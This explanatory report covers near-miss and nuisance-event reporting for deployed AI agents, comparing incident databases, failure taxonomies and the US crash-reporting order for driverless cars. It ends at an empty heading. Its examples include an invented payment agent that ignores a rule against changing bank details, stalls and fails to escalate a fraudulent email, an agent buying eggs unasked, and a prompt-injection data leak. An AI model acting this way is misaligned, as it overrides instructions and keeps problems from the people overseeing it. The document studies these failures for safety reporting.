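# Reporting near misses and nuisance events from deployed AI agents

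## Near misses, nuisance events and early warning

Near-miss reporting means recording events that could have caused harm but did not, so that people can fix the cause before it hurts anyone. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list aviation, nuclear power, the chemical industry and construction among the fields that do it. The practice is still new for AI agents. An AI agent is a system that acts towards a goal with some independence, such as a driverless taxi or a program that edits files, sends emails and pays bills. A deployed agent is one in real use. Much of what goes wrong with deployed agents never makes the news. An agent may stop halfway through a job, get in the way of other people's work, do something it was told not to do, or leave a problem for someone who arrives hours later.

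In an invented case, a company uses an agent to prepare the supplier payments that go out every Friday morning. The finance manager has told it never to change a supplier's bank details. On Thursday night an email arrives, apparently from a supplier, with a new account number, and the agent updates the record. It then finds an invoice that does not match its order and repeats the same check until morning, keeping the payment file open, which prevents anyone else from editing it. At 1 a.m. it posts a request for help in a chat channel, but the clerk responsible for the channel doesn't read it until 11. She stops the agent, notices the changed account number, and calls the supplier, who confirms that the email was fraudulent. The payments go out on Monday. Two people have lost most of a day, but the company has avoided paying £80,000 to a thief.

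The failure that wasted time also prevented the theft. If the invoice had matched its order, the agent would have paid the thief before anyone arrived at work.

### Incidents and hazards

An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour led to actual harm. The OECD, through which mostly wealthy countries coordinate economic policy, defines the term more fully in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to injury or damage to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human rights or of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. The paper's definition of an AI hazard uses the same list of harms, but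 the event or circumstance only "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which explains how its tracker of news reports works, repeats both definitions without changing their substance, and *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) builds on them.

Even a small financial loss can count as an ordinary incident. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby. It instead bought a dozen on his card for about $31. Perset and Aranda place financial harm under harm to property and name no minimum sum, so on a literal reading the purchase is an AI incident. The Friday payments would also be one if a supplier charged a late fee.

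A nuisance event is a failure that costs people time, access or work but causes no injury or lasting damage. The OECD has no term for it. The closest match in its survey of existing definitions, *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023), is "negligible" harm, the lowest level of a severity scale from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That level covers minor inconvenience or expense that someone can easily remedy. The line between a nuisance event and a small incident will always be somewhat arbitrary, since a clerk's lost morning can also count as a financial loss.

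### What counts as a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by chance or because someone or something intercepted it. The OECD's experts initially used a scale that ran from hazard through near miss and incident to severe incident, and they illustrated it with driverless cars. Cars on sale with known defects are a hazard. If one of them fails to stop at a junction, that is a near miss if nobody is harmed and an incident if someone is. Perset and colleagues report that the experts later merged near misses into the hazard category because they saw no objective way to determine when an event had come close to causing an incident.

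That objection is serious, but the merger has a drawback. A defect is a condition that persists for as long as the car is on the road, while running through a junction is an event that can be counted because it happens at a particular time and place. If both are hazards, a count of hazards is not a count of near misses. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), systems-safety researchers generally use "hazard" for system conditions that can lead to a loss that has not yet happened. It is clearer to keep the word for such conditions, whether or not any event has followed from them. In the payment case, the hazard was that the agent could change bank details at all, which had been true since the day the company switched it on.

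The OECD's early wording was also narrower in that it covered only harm avoided "as a matter of circumstance and not due to safety measures". The Friday payments qualify because the mismatched invoice was luck, but they would not if the bank's fraud filter had caught the transfer instead. This seems too strict. The company needs to know when a fraud filter catches a transfer that every earlier check missed, because it was down to its last defence. But the wider sense in principle includes every bad transfer that any filter ever stopped, so whoever adopts it has to decide which interceptions are worth reporting.

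This vocabulary is not settled. Wei and Heim say that hazards become "situations" once the system meets the outside world, and they use "incident" for both near misses and harmful events. They would therefore call the run through an empty junction an incident, while the OECD would call it a hazard. The wording also has legal effects. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act defined serious incidents to include those that "might have led" to a death or serious damage, but the text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024 includes only events that do lead to such harm. The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation has the "might have led" wording. Banking rules have long taken near misses into account. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that the Basel II rules on operational risk treat near-miss data as an input to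 risk management.

### Where the two overlap

Whether an event is a nuisance depends on the trouble it caused, while whether it is a near miss depends on the harm it could have caused. An event that ends without injury or lasting damage can therefore be a near miss, a nuisance event, both or neither.

| | It could not have caused serious harm | It could have caused serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **It cost someone time, access or work** | Nuisance event only: an agent holds a shared spreadsheet open all morning | Nuisance event and near miss: the Friday payments |
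| **It cost nobody anything** | Neither: an agent's search fails once and works at the second try | Near miss only: a driverless car runs through an empty junction |

The rows are easy to fill in because the clerk knows how long she waited. The columns require a judgement of potential severity, the worst harm that an event could credibly have caused, which nobody can observe. Two sensible people may disagree about whether an open spreadsheet could have led to anything worse, since that depends on what was in it and who needed it that morning. The OECD's experts gave up near misses as a separate class because of this difficulty, but moving the events into another class does not remove it.

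The loss an event causes therefore also can't be used to judge its danger. Events in the bottom right-hand cell are difficult to deal with because they cause no loss, so nobody has much reason to complain. Without a complaint, an event may leave no trace outside the agent's own logs.

A nuisance alarm is an alert that needs no action, such as a smoke detector going off over burnt toast, whereas a nuisance event is a real failure with real consequences, even if no alert goes off. Nuisance alarms can contribute to nuisance events. Suppose the agent in the payment case had posted forty routine notices a night in that chat channel for months. The clerk would have had good reason to leave it until 11, and the alarms would have helped cause the delay. Anyone who treats the number of alerts as the number of failures will count alerts that needed no action and miss failures that set off no alert.

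### Indicators, exposure and thresholds

A lagging indicator measures harm that has already happened, such as deaths or money lost. A leading indicator changes before serious harm does and so can warn of it. Many measures sound like leading indicators, but checking their timing shows whether they are. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) compared two candidates, an "orphan ratio" and a "control drift rate", with the incident rate one month later in a scenario without governance. Judging by their names, these measure roughly how many agents lack an owner and how far their controls have slipped. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, the correlation was about 0.6 for a medium-sized organisation and a little over 0.4 for a small one. For a large one it was nearly −0.5, apparently because the indicators kept rising after the incident rate had levelled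 off. Higher indicator values at the large organisation therefore tended to precede lower incident rates, the opposite of what a manager relying on the medium-sized result would have expected.

Exposure is the amount of use in which events could have occurred, such as tasks, hours or miles. It is the denominator that turns a count into a rate. A raw count of reports mixes three quantities:

reported events = exposure × events per unit of exposure × share of events reported

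Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks in March, 5 per cent of them stall, and staff report a fifth of the stalls. That makes 10 reports. In April the agent does 4,000 tasks, the stall rate falls to 2.5 per cent, and staff still report a fifth of the stalls. The number of reports doubles to 20, even though the stall rate has halved. Reports would also have doubled with no change in the agent or its workload if staff had started to report two-fifths of the stalls.

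For most deployed agents, outsiders know neither how much the agents are used nor what share of incidents is reported. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI incident databases cannot measure risk without data on both. In the main group of records in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), 54 per cent of those on fully autonomous systems involved realised harm, against 8 per cent of those on assistants. Kumar, HN and colleagues say this difference is not a finding about autonomy, because they have no figures for how much each kind of system is used, and because the records on autonomous systems contain a much larger share of real-world failures, as opposed to researchers' demonstrations.

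A reporting threshold is the condition an event must meet before someone requires or accepts a report of it. Wei and Heim say the threshold should let in most of the events that people could learn from, without overloading the system with reports that may be of no use. They note that a threshold can rest on outcomes, system behaviours or breaches of procedure, and for near misses this choice matters more than the exact level. A rule to report any loss above £10,000 would miss the Friday payments, but a rule to report any unauthorised change to bank details would cover them, even if the clerk had come in early and nobody had lost any time.

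### Four kinds of failure

The payment case contains four failures that recur with agents of very different kinds.

- A **stall** occurs when an agent stops making progress and does not finish, hand over or withdraw. The agent that repeats one check all night is busy, but it has stalled.
- **Blocked work** occurs when an agent's action or inaction prevents other people or systems from doing theirs. Here it was the open payment file.
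- An **ignored instruction** is an act against a valid, current instruction or limit that had reached the agent. The finance manager's rule about bank details was all of these.
- **Slow escalation** is a long gap between the time when a problem should have come before a responsible person and the time when that person acts. Ten hours of the gap lay between the agent's message and the clerk's reading it. The email with the new account number, which the agent ought to have raised on Thursday night, it never raised.

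Researchers have worked on some of these more than others. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures from the records of agents' runs, includes yes/no questions for identifying a failure similar to ignoring an instruction. The questions are whether the agent had the right goal, whether it already had the information it needed at that step, and whether it then skipped, reordered or added an action where the policy required something else. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into twelve failure modes. One of them, insufficient control, covers agents that break a constraint set before they started. Another covers attempts to stop an agent, or to pass its work to a person, that fail to restore human control. None of the twelve is specifically for an agent that merely stops, or for one that keeps other people from their work. This is only weak evidence that such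 events are rare, because Wang and colleagues drew on repositories of harms and controversies and left out candidates in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. They also warn that their counts describe what people reported, not how often each failure occurs.

Whether the payment case is one event or four depends on the counting unit, the rule for what counts as one event. Kumar and colleagues merge all reports of an event into a single record, while Wang and colleagues let one incident carry several failure modes. Under both rules, the payment case would be one record with four labels, which seems about right. A company that logged it as four separate events would appear to have four times as many events as a company that logged a similar case once.

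### Few large events, many small ones

Learning from serious events is slow because they are rare, and each one does its damage before anyone can learn from it. Minor events are much more common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18 per cent did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. Another estimate they cite is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If agents fail in similar proportions, anyone who waits for serious cases will miss nearly all the evidence. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) concludes that organisations should treat near misses as data about the health of a deployment rather than as isolated anecdotes.

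An event that ended without harm is a near miss only if it could have caused harm. Some of that 82 per cent may never have been capable of hurting anyone, and the same will be true of agents that hold spreadsheets open. A large number of small events is also weak evidence about large ones unless the two share causes, which is an empirical question. If the company in the payment case stopped its agent from stalling and changed nothing else, its clerks would no longer lose their mornings and its count of nuisance events would fall, but the next fraudulent email would still cost it £80,000.

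## What AI incident databases record and what they leave out

Suppose a robotaxi stops in a narrow street and holds up an ambulance for six minutes. The patient is fine, but a passer-by films the scene and a local television station airs the video. Five public databases could record this event, and they would label and count it differently. The Friday payments would probably appear in none of them, even though £80,000 was at risk, because nobody outside the company and its supplier heard about the case.

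### Where the records come from

The AI Incident Database has been public since November 2020. People submit reports, including news articles, court filings and regulators' notices, and human editors decide whether they describe an incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) wrote in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that most reports came from the popular press. The sources were similar in September 2026, when reports of the newest incidents on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page came from three broadcasters, a Swiss news site and a district attorney's press release.

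AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also relies on people who select public sources by hand. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, which may be why it collects controversies as well as incidents. When Wang and colleagues copied both databases in June 2026, AIAAIC had 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database had 1,505. They compared 20 incidents from AIAAIC with 16 from the AI Incident Database, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. This small overlap suggests that neither collection is close to complete.

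The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor works without human editors. A company called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. Language models from OpenAI then classify the AI-related events as incidents, hazards or neither. The OECD says that about 1,000 events a day yield around 10 incidents or hazards, though a note on the same page gives the figure as 30. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit events directly and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

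The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and give each incident new labels, as described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025). The tracker collects no events of its own, so it also lacks any that the database's editors never saw.

The Agent Incident Registry, the newest of the five, covers only agents. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source for it, including the existing incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, and legal and regulatory records. It depends less on journalists than the other four do, but it still depends on someone having published an account of each incident.

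### The harm threshold

Most of these databases will accept the robotaxi's six minutes only if they count as harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors: whether there is a specific event; whether an AI system is identifiable; whether the system helped cause the event, so that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it; whether there is harm, or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience; and whether at least one source supports the essentials.

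Most nuisance events fail the fourth question. A user's annoyance or a product's failure to answer is not enough. Even thousands of complaints that a chatbot is offline don't count as an incident unless the outage had a further consequence, such as interrupting emergency care or causing a material financial loss.

Atherton and McGregor say that obstructing traffic or interfering with emergency responders is ordinarily serious enough to count as an incident, so a robotaxi that blocks a street would usually be included. A software agent that keeps a shared spreadsheet locked all morning also blocks other people's work, but an editor would probably consider that friction and leave it out. The distinction has some merit, since a blocked street affects strangers who never chose to use the product. But it also means that differences in how often vehicles and software appear to block people in this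 database would mostly reflect the editors' rule.

AIAAIC has a looser test. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes its definition of an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". A locked spreadsheet is a disruption, so it could qualify if it became public. Some very small events have entered the database this way. Wang and colleagues cite an AIAAIC record of a German man's Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. while he was out, until the police came in and unplugged it.

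The main argument for setting a threshold for what counts as an incident is the labour involved. McGregor and colleagues point out that each new incident takes an editor's time and creates further work to investigate and classify it, so handling every event manually would soon overwhelm the people doing it. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* adds that incident data should serve clear goals and give people something to act on. Atherton and McGregor want a threshold low enough to include a corrected court filing or a narrowly avoided collision, but not so low that every software defect counts as an incident.

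This is a good argument for a public archive that a few people compile by hand, but it is weaker for a company whose agent already logs everything it does, because the company has a record whether or not anyone gets hurt.

### Near harm, issues and hazards

The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, which it calls "near harm", and files them as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights.

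Under the current rule, an event counts as near harm if the system helped to create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something independent of the system prevented it. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this definition, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. A bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning fraudster also counts as an outside intervention.

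The Friday payments look like near harm under this rule, since the clerk's call to the supplier exposed the fraud. The rule is broader than the OECD experts' early wording, which left out harm that a safety measure had prevented. A transfer caught by a bank's fraud filter could arguably be included, because the filter is a safety measure but is independent of the company's agent. The rule excludes everything that the agent's own controls catch, such as a change of bank details that a permission check refuses. Atherton and McGregor exclude these cases because they don't want every blocked attack in the database. But a company that wants to know how often its agent tries something dangerous would need records of those refusals most of all.

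The database has a second tier, called "issues", for risks without a qualifying event. McGregor and colleagues proposed it in 2022, when reports that didn't meet the criteria for incidents had piled up in the queue. At least nine of them were about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, and the editors were holding these until someone documented a misidentification. The proposal followed the practice in computer security, where databases list known vulnerabilities whether or not anyone has exploited them. McGregor and colleagues also expected a second tier to encourage disclosure if governments start to penalise companies that hide incidents, since a company could file a report and dispute its classification later.

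An issue is closer to a hazard than to a near miss. Paeth and colleagues planned to align the term with the OECD's "hazard", but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

Some records in the AI Incident Database carry extra labels from CSET, including a field called "Harm nearly missed?" that records whether harm occurred or the event was a near miss. On the database's *CSETv0* page, 41 of 100 incidents are labeled "harm caused", 15 "near miss" and 44 "unclear/unknown". Two annotators classified each incident independently. The large number of unclear answers suggests that public reports often lack the facts needed to tell a near miss from a harmful event. Paeth and colleagues describe a related difficulty in knowing whether an intangible harm happened or only could have.

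The OECD's monitor has no label for near misses, and its "AI Hazard" label is a poor substitute. The monitor has applied it to a news story about a United Nations warning on the risks of advanced and agentic AI, and to another about lobbying and policy deliberations. Nothing had gone wrong in either story. A rise in the hazard count could therefore reflect more dangerous events, such as cars running through junctions, or only more coverage of speeches and policy debates.

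### What counts as one event

The AI Incident Database groups multiple reports of one event under one incident. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates, the database adds the regulator's notice to the existing record.

Incident counts tend to understate repeated failures, and nuisance events typically recur. If robotaxis of the same model block an ambulance every week for the same reason, each case after the first may be a "variant", a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants to save labour and proposed collecting them under the first incident of their kind. Editors may still open a new incident if merging would hide a different place or official response.

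The OECD's monitor counts clusters of news articles. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. One entry can also cover several occurrences. The OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* covers multiple occasions on which driverless cars blocked ambulances and fire trucks or drove into emergency scenes, because a regulator's warning put them in the news together. The monitor's automatic explanation is that they "have caused or could cause harm", which doesn't show how many were incidents and how many were near misses.

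| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | MIT tracker | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | Public reports, checked by editors | Public sources, selected by hand | News articles, collected automatically | The AI Incident Database | 17 kinds of public source |
| **Admission rule** | Specific event with harm or near harm | Public disruption, loss, emergency or crisis; also controversies | A language model judges it an incident or hazard | None of its own | Agent-specific mechanism, with a source and a quotation |
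| **One record is** | One event or connected episode | One incident or controversy | One cluster of news | One AI Incident Database incident | One event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability |
| **Main labels** | Developer, deployer, harmed party, system | Risk, harm, sector, system | Harm type, severity, country, people affected | Risk type, cause, severity of harm | Who acted, autonomy, mechanism, realised harm |
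| **Output** | Searchable site, downloadable copies | Website and spreadsheet | Website, updated daily | Dashboards | Website with permanent links and exports |
| **Near misses** | Incidents, if something outside the system prevented harm | Not a separate class in its definition | No label; possibly hazards | No separate severity category | Possible, as records without realised harm |

The labels also determine what a user can search for. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024), from AIAAIC's team, presents a classification of harms designed for the general public. The MIT tracker rates severity in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, damage to property and privacy infringement. None covers lost time or blocked access, so the waiting ambulance would have to go under another category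 or score nothing. Mylius found in spot checks that roughly a fifth of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. An error of that size could determine whether an event near the bottom of the scale looks harmful.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The registry is the closest thing so far to a public record of agent failures, so the number of near misses in it matters. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidates. They compared identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and titles to find duplicates, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record quotes a sentence from a source the team retrieved. The team excluded another 52 leads from the statistics because they had no retrievable support.

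The registry counts a record as "realised harm" only if a real party suffered a real consequence. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in the email. The registry lists it as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

A separate label gives the way in which the event became public. The two are closely related:

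| Disclosure class | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure: no adversary set it off | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a vulnerability or threat in a real product | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| **Total** | **487** | **184** |

In Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, stalls, blocked work and ignored instructions would mostly count as safety failures. Of the 92 records in that class, 87 involved realised harm, so at most five can be near misses with no consequences for anyone. According to its site, the registry accepts safety near misses without realised harm, so its rules do not explain why it has so few.

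The registry as a whole has 303 records without realised harm. Of these, 280 are disclosed vulnerabilities or research demonstrations, which are more like hazards because they show what an agent could do if someone attacked it. Another 18 are attacks or attempts in real use, and the remaining five are the safety failures.

Kumar and colleagues decline to infer failure rates from these records. They have no exposure figures, and the number of records is unreliable because it depends on who publishes. In the main group, generative systems that acted themselves, 24 per cent of records involve realised harm. Removing one security researcher's website, which supplied many of the records, raises that share to 31 per cent, and removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent. The share therefore depends on which sources are included, even when agents' behaviour is unchanged. Cases in which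 a safeguard held seldom become public, and one record may represent a single victim or a campaign with thousands.

The link between autonomy and harm, which they had already warned about, illustrates the danger. When they reweighted the full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure classes, the share with realised harm was 42 per cent for assistants and 45 per cent for fully autonomous systems. Most of the apparent effect disappeared, although these figures are not reliable either, because some of the underlying groups contain only one or two records.

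A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree independently. Kumar and colleagues also declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. Vulnerabilities and demonstrations make up 285 of the 487 records. This may only reflect how much security researchers publish, but it makes the registry a better source on how agents can be attacked than on how they get stuck.

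### The Carnegie Mellon taxonomy

Researchers often build classifications of AI failures from these databases. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues mention two, a classification of privacy risks based on 321 incidents and one of system failures based on 283. Anything missing from the databases is also missing from these classifications, and researchers usually filter the incidents further.

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built such a classification for agents. They searched all 3,754 records in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database for the names of agent products, the databases' "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in titles. This produced 979 records, or 950 after they removed duplicates. They then read the sources and excluded 255 candidates. In 135 cases the system was not an agent, and in 68 the failure did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.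 They excluded the other 52 because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm, though some of these were presumably near misses.

That left 695 incidents. The search probably missed many others, since a check of 280 records it had passed over found 23 that belonged in the study. If that proportion holds for all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 230 incidents, a quarter of the total. All 23 fit the existing categories, which suggests that the categories are sound even though the counts are probably too low.

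The twelve failure modes fall into three stages:

- **During interaction:** users don't know that they are dealing with an AI or what its role is (unclear agent role); they can't tell where information came from (unclear provenance) or what the agent is doing (limited visibility); they can't easily pause, redirect or limit it (insufficient control); or it does more than they asked (boundary violation).
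- **When wrong:** nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people (failure goes undetected); people see the problem but have no real chance to stop it (no timely intervention); an attempt to stop the agent or pass the work to a person doesn't restore control (intervention or handoff failure); or nobody can undo or remedy the result (no effective repair).
- **Over time:** the agent's behaviour moves away from its role or from what the user now wants (accumulated behavioural drift); permission given for one purpose spreads to others (overextension of delegated authority); or people come to depend on the agent for support or judgement (unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency).

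Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce), ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear agent role, and was 0.95 for whether the agent had low or high autonomy. For the earlier decision about which candidates to include, kappa was 0.85 in a sample of 50. Agreement was high, so people can evidently apply the categories consistently once they have a description of an event. The shortage of near misses is therefore not a sign that agent failures are too vague to classify.

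### Fields that are missing

Wang and colleagues also report that neither database records how autonomously an agent ran, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether a person had to approve the next step at a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the outcome, or who bore the harm.

The AI Incident Database does have a field for harmed or nearly harmed parties, and CSET's optional labels include a level of autonomy. But Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that only 214 of more than 750 incidents had any CSET labels, so a search by autonomy would miss most of the collection. The database's main fields have no equivalent for the other three items.

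Incident databases also lack detail about timing. Turri and Dzombak (2023), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared the fields of several databases and found beginning and ending dates in the AI Incident Database but only a year in AIAAIC. Even an exact date doesn't show whether an agent held up an ambulance for six minutes or an hour.

Adding fields would not be enough, because the sources often lack the information to fill them. The registry built by Kumar and colleagues already has fields for many of these facts, but for 390 of its 487 records, the sources do not show whether a safeguard worked. The agent's level of access to its tools is unknown for all 487, and information on reversibility was too sparse to analyse. A journalist writing about a deleted database has no particular reason to ask how many steps the agent had taken since someone last approved one, but the company that ran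 the agent could often look it up.

### Why minor events rarely become public

A minor event reaches a database only if someone notices it, understands that an AI system was involved, and has a reason to tell an outsider, and a journalist then finds it interesting. Inside a company, the first person to notice is usually an employee, whose natural response is to fix the problem and return to work. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn that harms inside private organisations, and harms that look like ordinary administration, may be underrepresented. They expect prominent companies, spectacular events and wealthy countries to be overrepresented.

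Minor incidents can be newsworthy, however. Of the 99 incidents with a severity rating on the CSETv0 page, 46 were "negligible", the level for minor inconvenience or expense. Journalists are likely to cover a speaker that plays party music in an empty flat or an agent that buys eggs without permission. They are less likely to cover an agent that repeats the same invoice check until morning, especially if it has happened many times before. The databases therefore record odd small events but miss the routine ones that might reveal a pattern.

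Changes over time have the same problem. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. This is a reasonable way to study public attention, but a falling share doesn't necessarily mean that a problem has become less common. It may have become so common that newspapers no longer write about it.

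Invented numbers show how strong the filter could be. Suppose near misses are 300 times as common as harmful events, the upper estimate from other fields that Wei and Heim cite. Suppose also that half of all harmful events become public, but only one near miss in 10,000. For every 100 harmful events there are then 30,000 near misses, and a database of every public event would contain 50 harmful events and 3 near misses. Harmful events would make up 94 per cent of its records, almost exactly the proportion among the Agent Incident Registry's safety failures. But the proportion would be the same if near misses were rare and journalists covered every one, and nothing in the registry could show which is true.

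## The US standing order on automated-vehicle crashes

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency responsible for vehicle safety, has required companies that run driverless cars in the United States to report certain crashes under Standing General Order 2021-01. Before then, the agency heard about such crashes haphazardly, from the media, the police or companies that chose to tell it, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

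The order has exact definitions, deadlines and fines, which the public databases of AI incidents lack. But it applies only to crashes, so no one has to file a report if a robotaxi delays an ambulance for six minutes.

### Who must report, and when

The order binds only companies that NHTSA has named and served with it, so private owners have no duty to report. In May 2026 there were 106 such companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The list attached to the current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), includes carmakers such as Ford, developers of driverless cars such as Motional, and suppliers such as Nvidia.

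The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as the software in a robotaxi, can do all of the driving in at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human driver must pay full attention throughout. The reporting duties are broader for automated driving systems because no driver is expected to compensate for their mistakes.

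Under the order, a "crash" is a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's own vehicle is involved even if it touches nothing, as long as its steering, braking or other operation contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact.

The system must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. Without this window, a company could avoid reporting a crash if its software handed control back to the driver one second before impact. NHTSA says that 30 seconds allows for the handover and for confusion about which mode the car is in. However, the order may not cover a crash that follows a stall. If a system shuts down and leaves a car stopped in a traffic lane, and a truck hits the car two minutes later, the system was not engaged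 within the window.

The duty to report starts when the company has "notice" of the crash, which means information from any source and in any form, including a lawsuit, a customer's complaint or a news story. The company does not have to verify the information first. NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and accepts that some will be incomplete or wrong.

The deadline then depends on the outcome:

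- **Five calendar days** if the crash killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a vehicle striking a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, a crash after which any vehicle needs towing also qualifies.
- **The 15th of the following month** for less serious crashes that damaged property, but only for automated driving systems. The damage must probably exceed $1,000, unless the company's vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object. In those two cases any amount of damage is enough.

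The exceptions to the $1,000 rule depend on what the car did, regardless of the cost of the damage, and are the closest the order comes to collecting near misses. A robotaxi that scrapes a bollard has made an error that might be much worse if a child were there instead.

Companies must update a five-day report when they learn material new information about certain facts, such as the severity of injuries. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

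### A car that touches nothing

Suppose a driverless car with its automated driving system engaged stops in front of an ambulance, and the company knows about it. Whether the company must report the incident to NHTSA depends on small details of what happened.

| What happens next | Report due |
|---|---|
| The ambulance waits six minutes and nobody touches anything | None |
| The patient dies because the ambulance arrives late | None |
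| The ambulance scrapes the stopped car, causing $600 of damage | None |
| The car pulls aside and clips a bollard, causing $200 of damage | Monthly |
| The ambulance brakes and a van runs into it, causing $3,000 of damage, allegedly because the car was in the way | Monthly |
| A cyclist swerves around the car and another vehicle hits her, allegedly for the same reason | Within five days |

The exclusion of the patient's death is the hardest of these to accept. The order covers a $200 scrape but not a death caused by a blocked road, because a death counts only if it results from an impact. The rule is at least easy to apply, since a company employee can tell whether there was an impact without deciding whether six minutes affected a patient's survival. NHTSA defends its definition of a crash on this ground, saying it is meant to be objective and to spare companies subjective judgements about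 what qualifies.

### What the 2025 amendment removed

The current version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies no longer have to file monthly reports when they have no crashes, or scheduled updates when they have nothing to add. Usually only one company now has to report each crash. NHTSA also abolished a one-day deadline for some reports. It estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on the order, down from 31,319.

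Most of these changes are sensible administrative ones, but the amendment also removed some crashes from the reporting requirement. Consumer Reports, a non-profit organisation that tests products, objected that the need for a tow is no longer enough to make a Level 2 crash reportable. For automated driving systems, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, gives the example of a driverless car that is hit by another vehicle, with less than $1,000 of damage and no other serious consequence. The company had to report that crash before the amendment, but not after it.

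NHTSA designed this change to filter out cases in which someone drove into a stationary car. The agency says it has reviewed thousands of reports since 2021 and found that minor "fender benders" are less likely to give it anything to act on. Many of them presumably reflect the other driver's behavior more than the automated car's. But a car that brakes for no reason or stops unexpectedly is also likely to be hit. The report of a minor rear-end collision may be the only record of such a stop in federal data, and NHTSA has now made most of those reports optional.

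NHTSA acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, and it still requires a report if the result is severe. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Crashes like these must still be reported, but no version of the order would have required a report of any earlier stops of the same kind that ended without a collision.

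### NHTSA's reply to its critics

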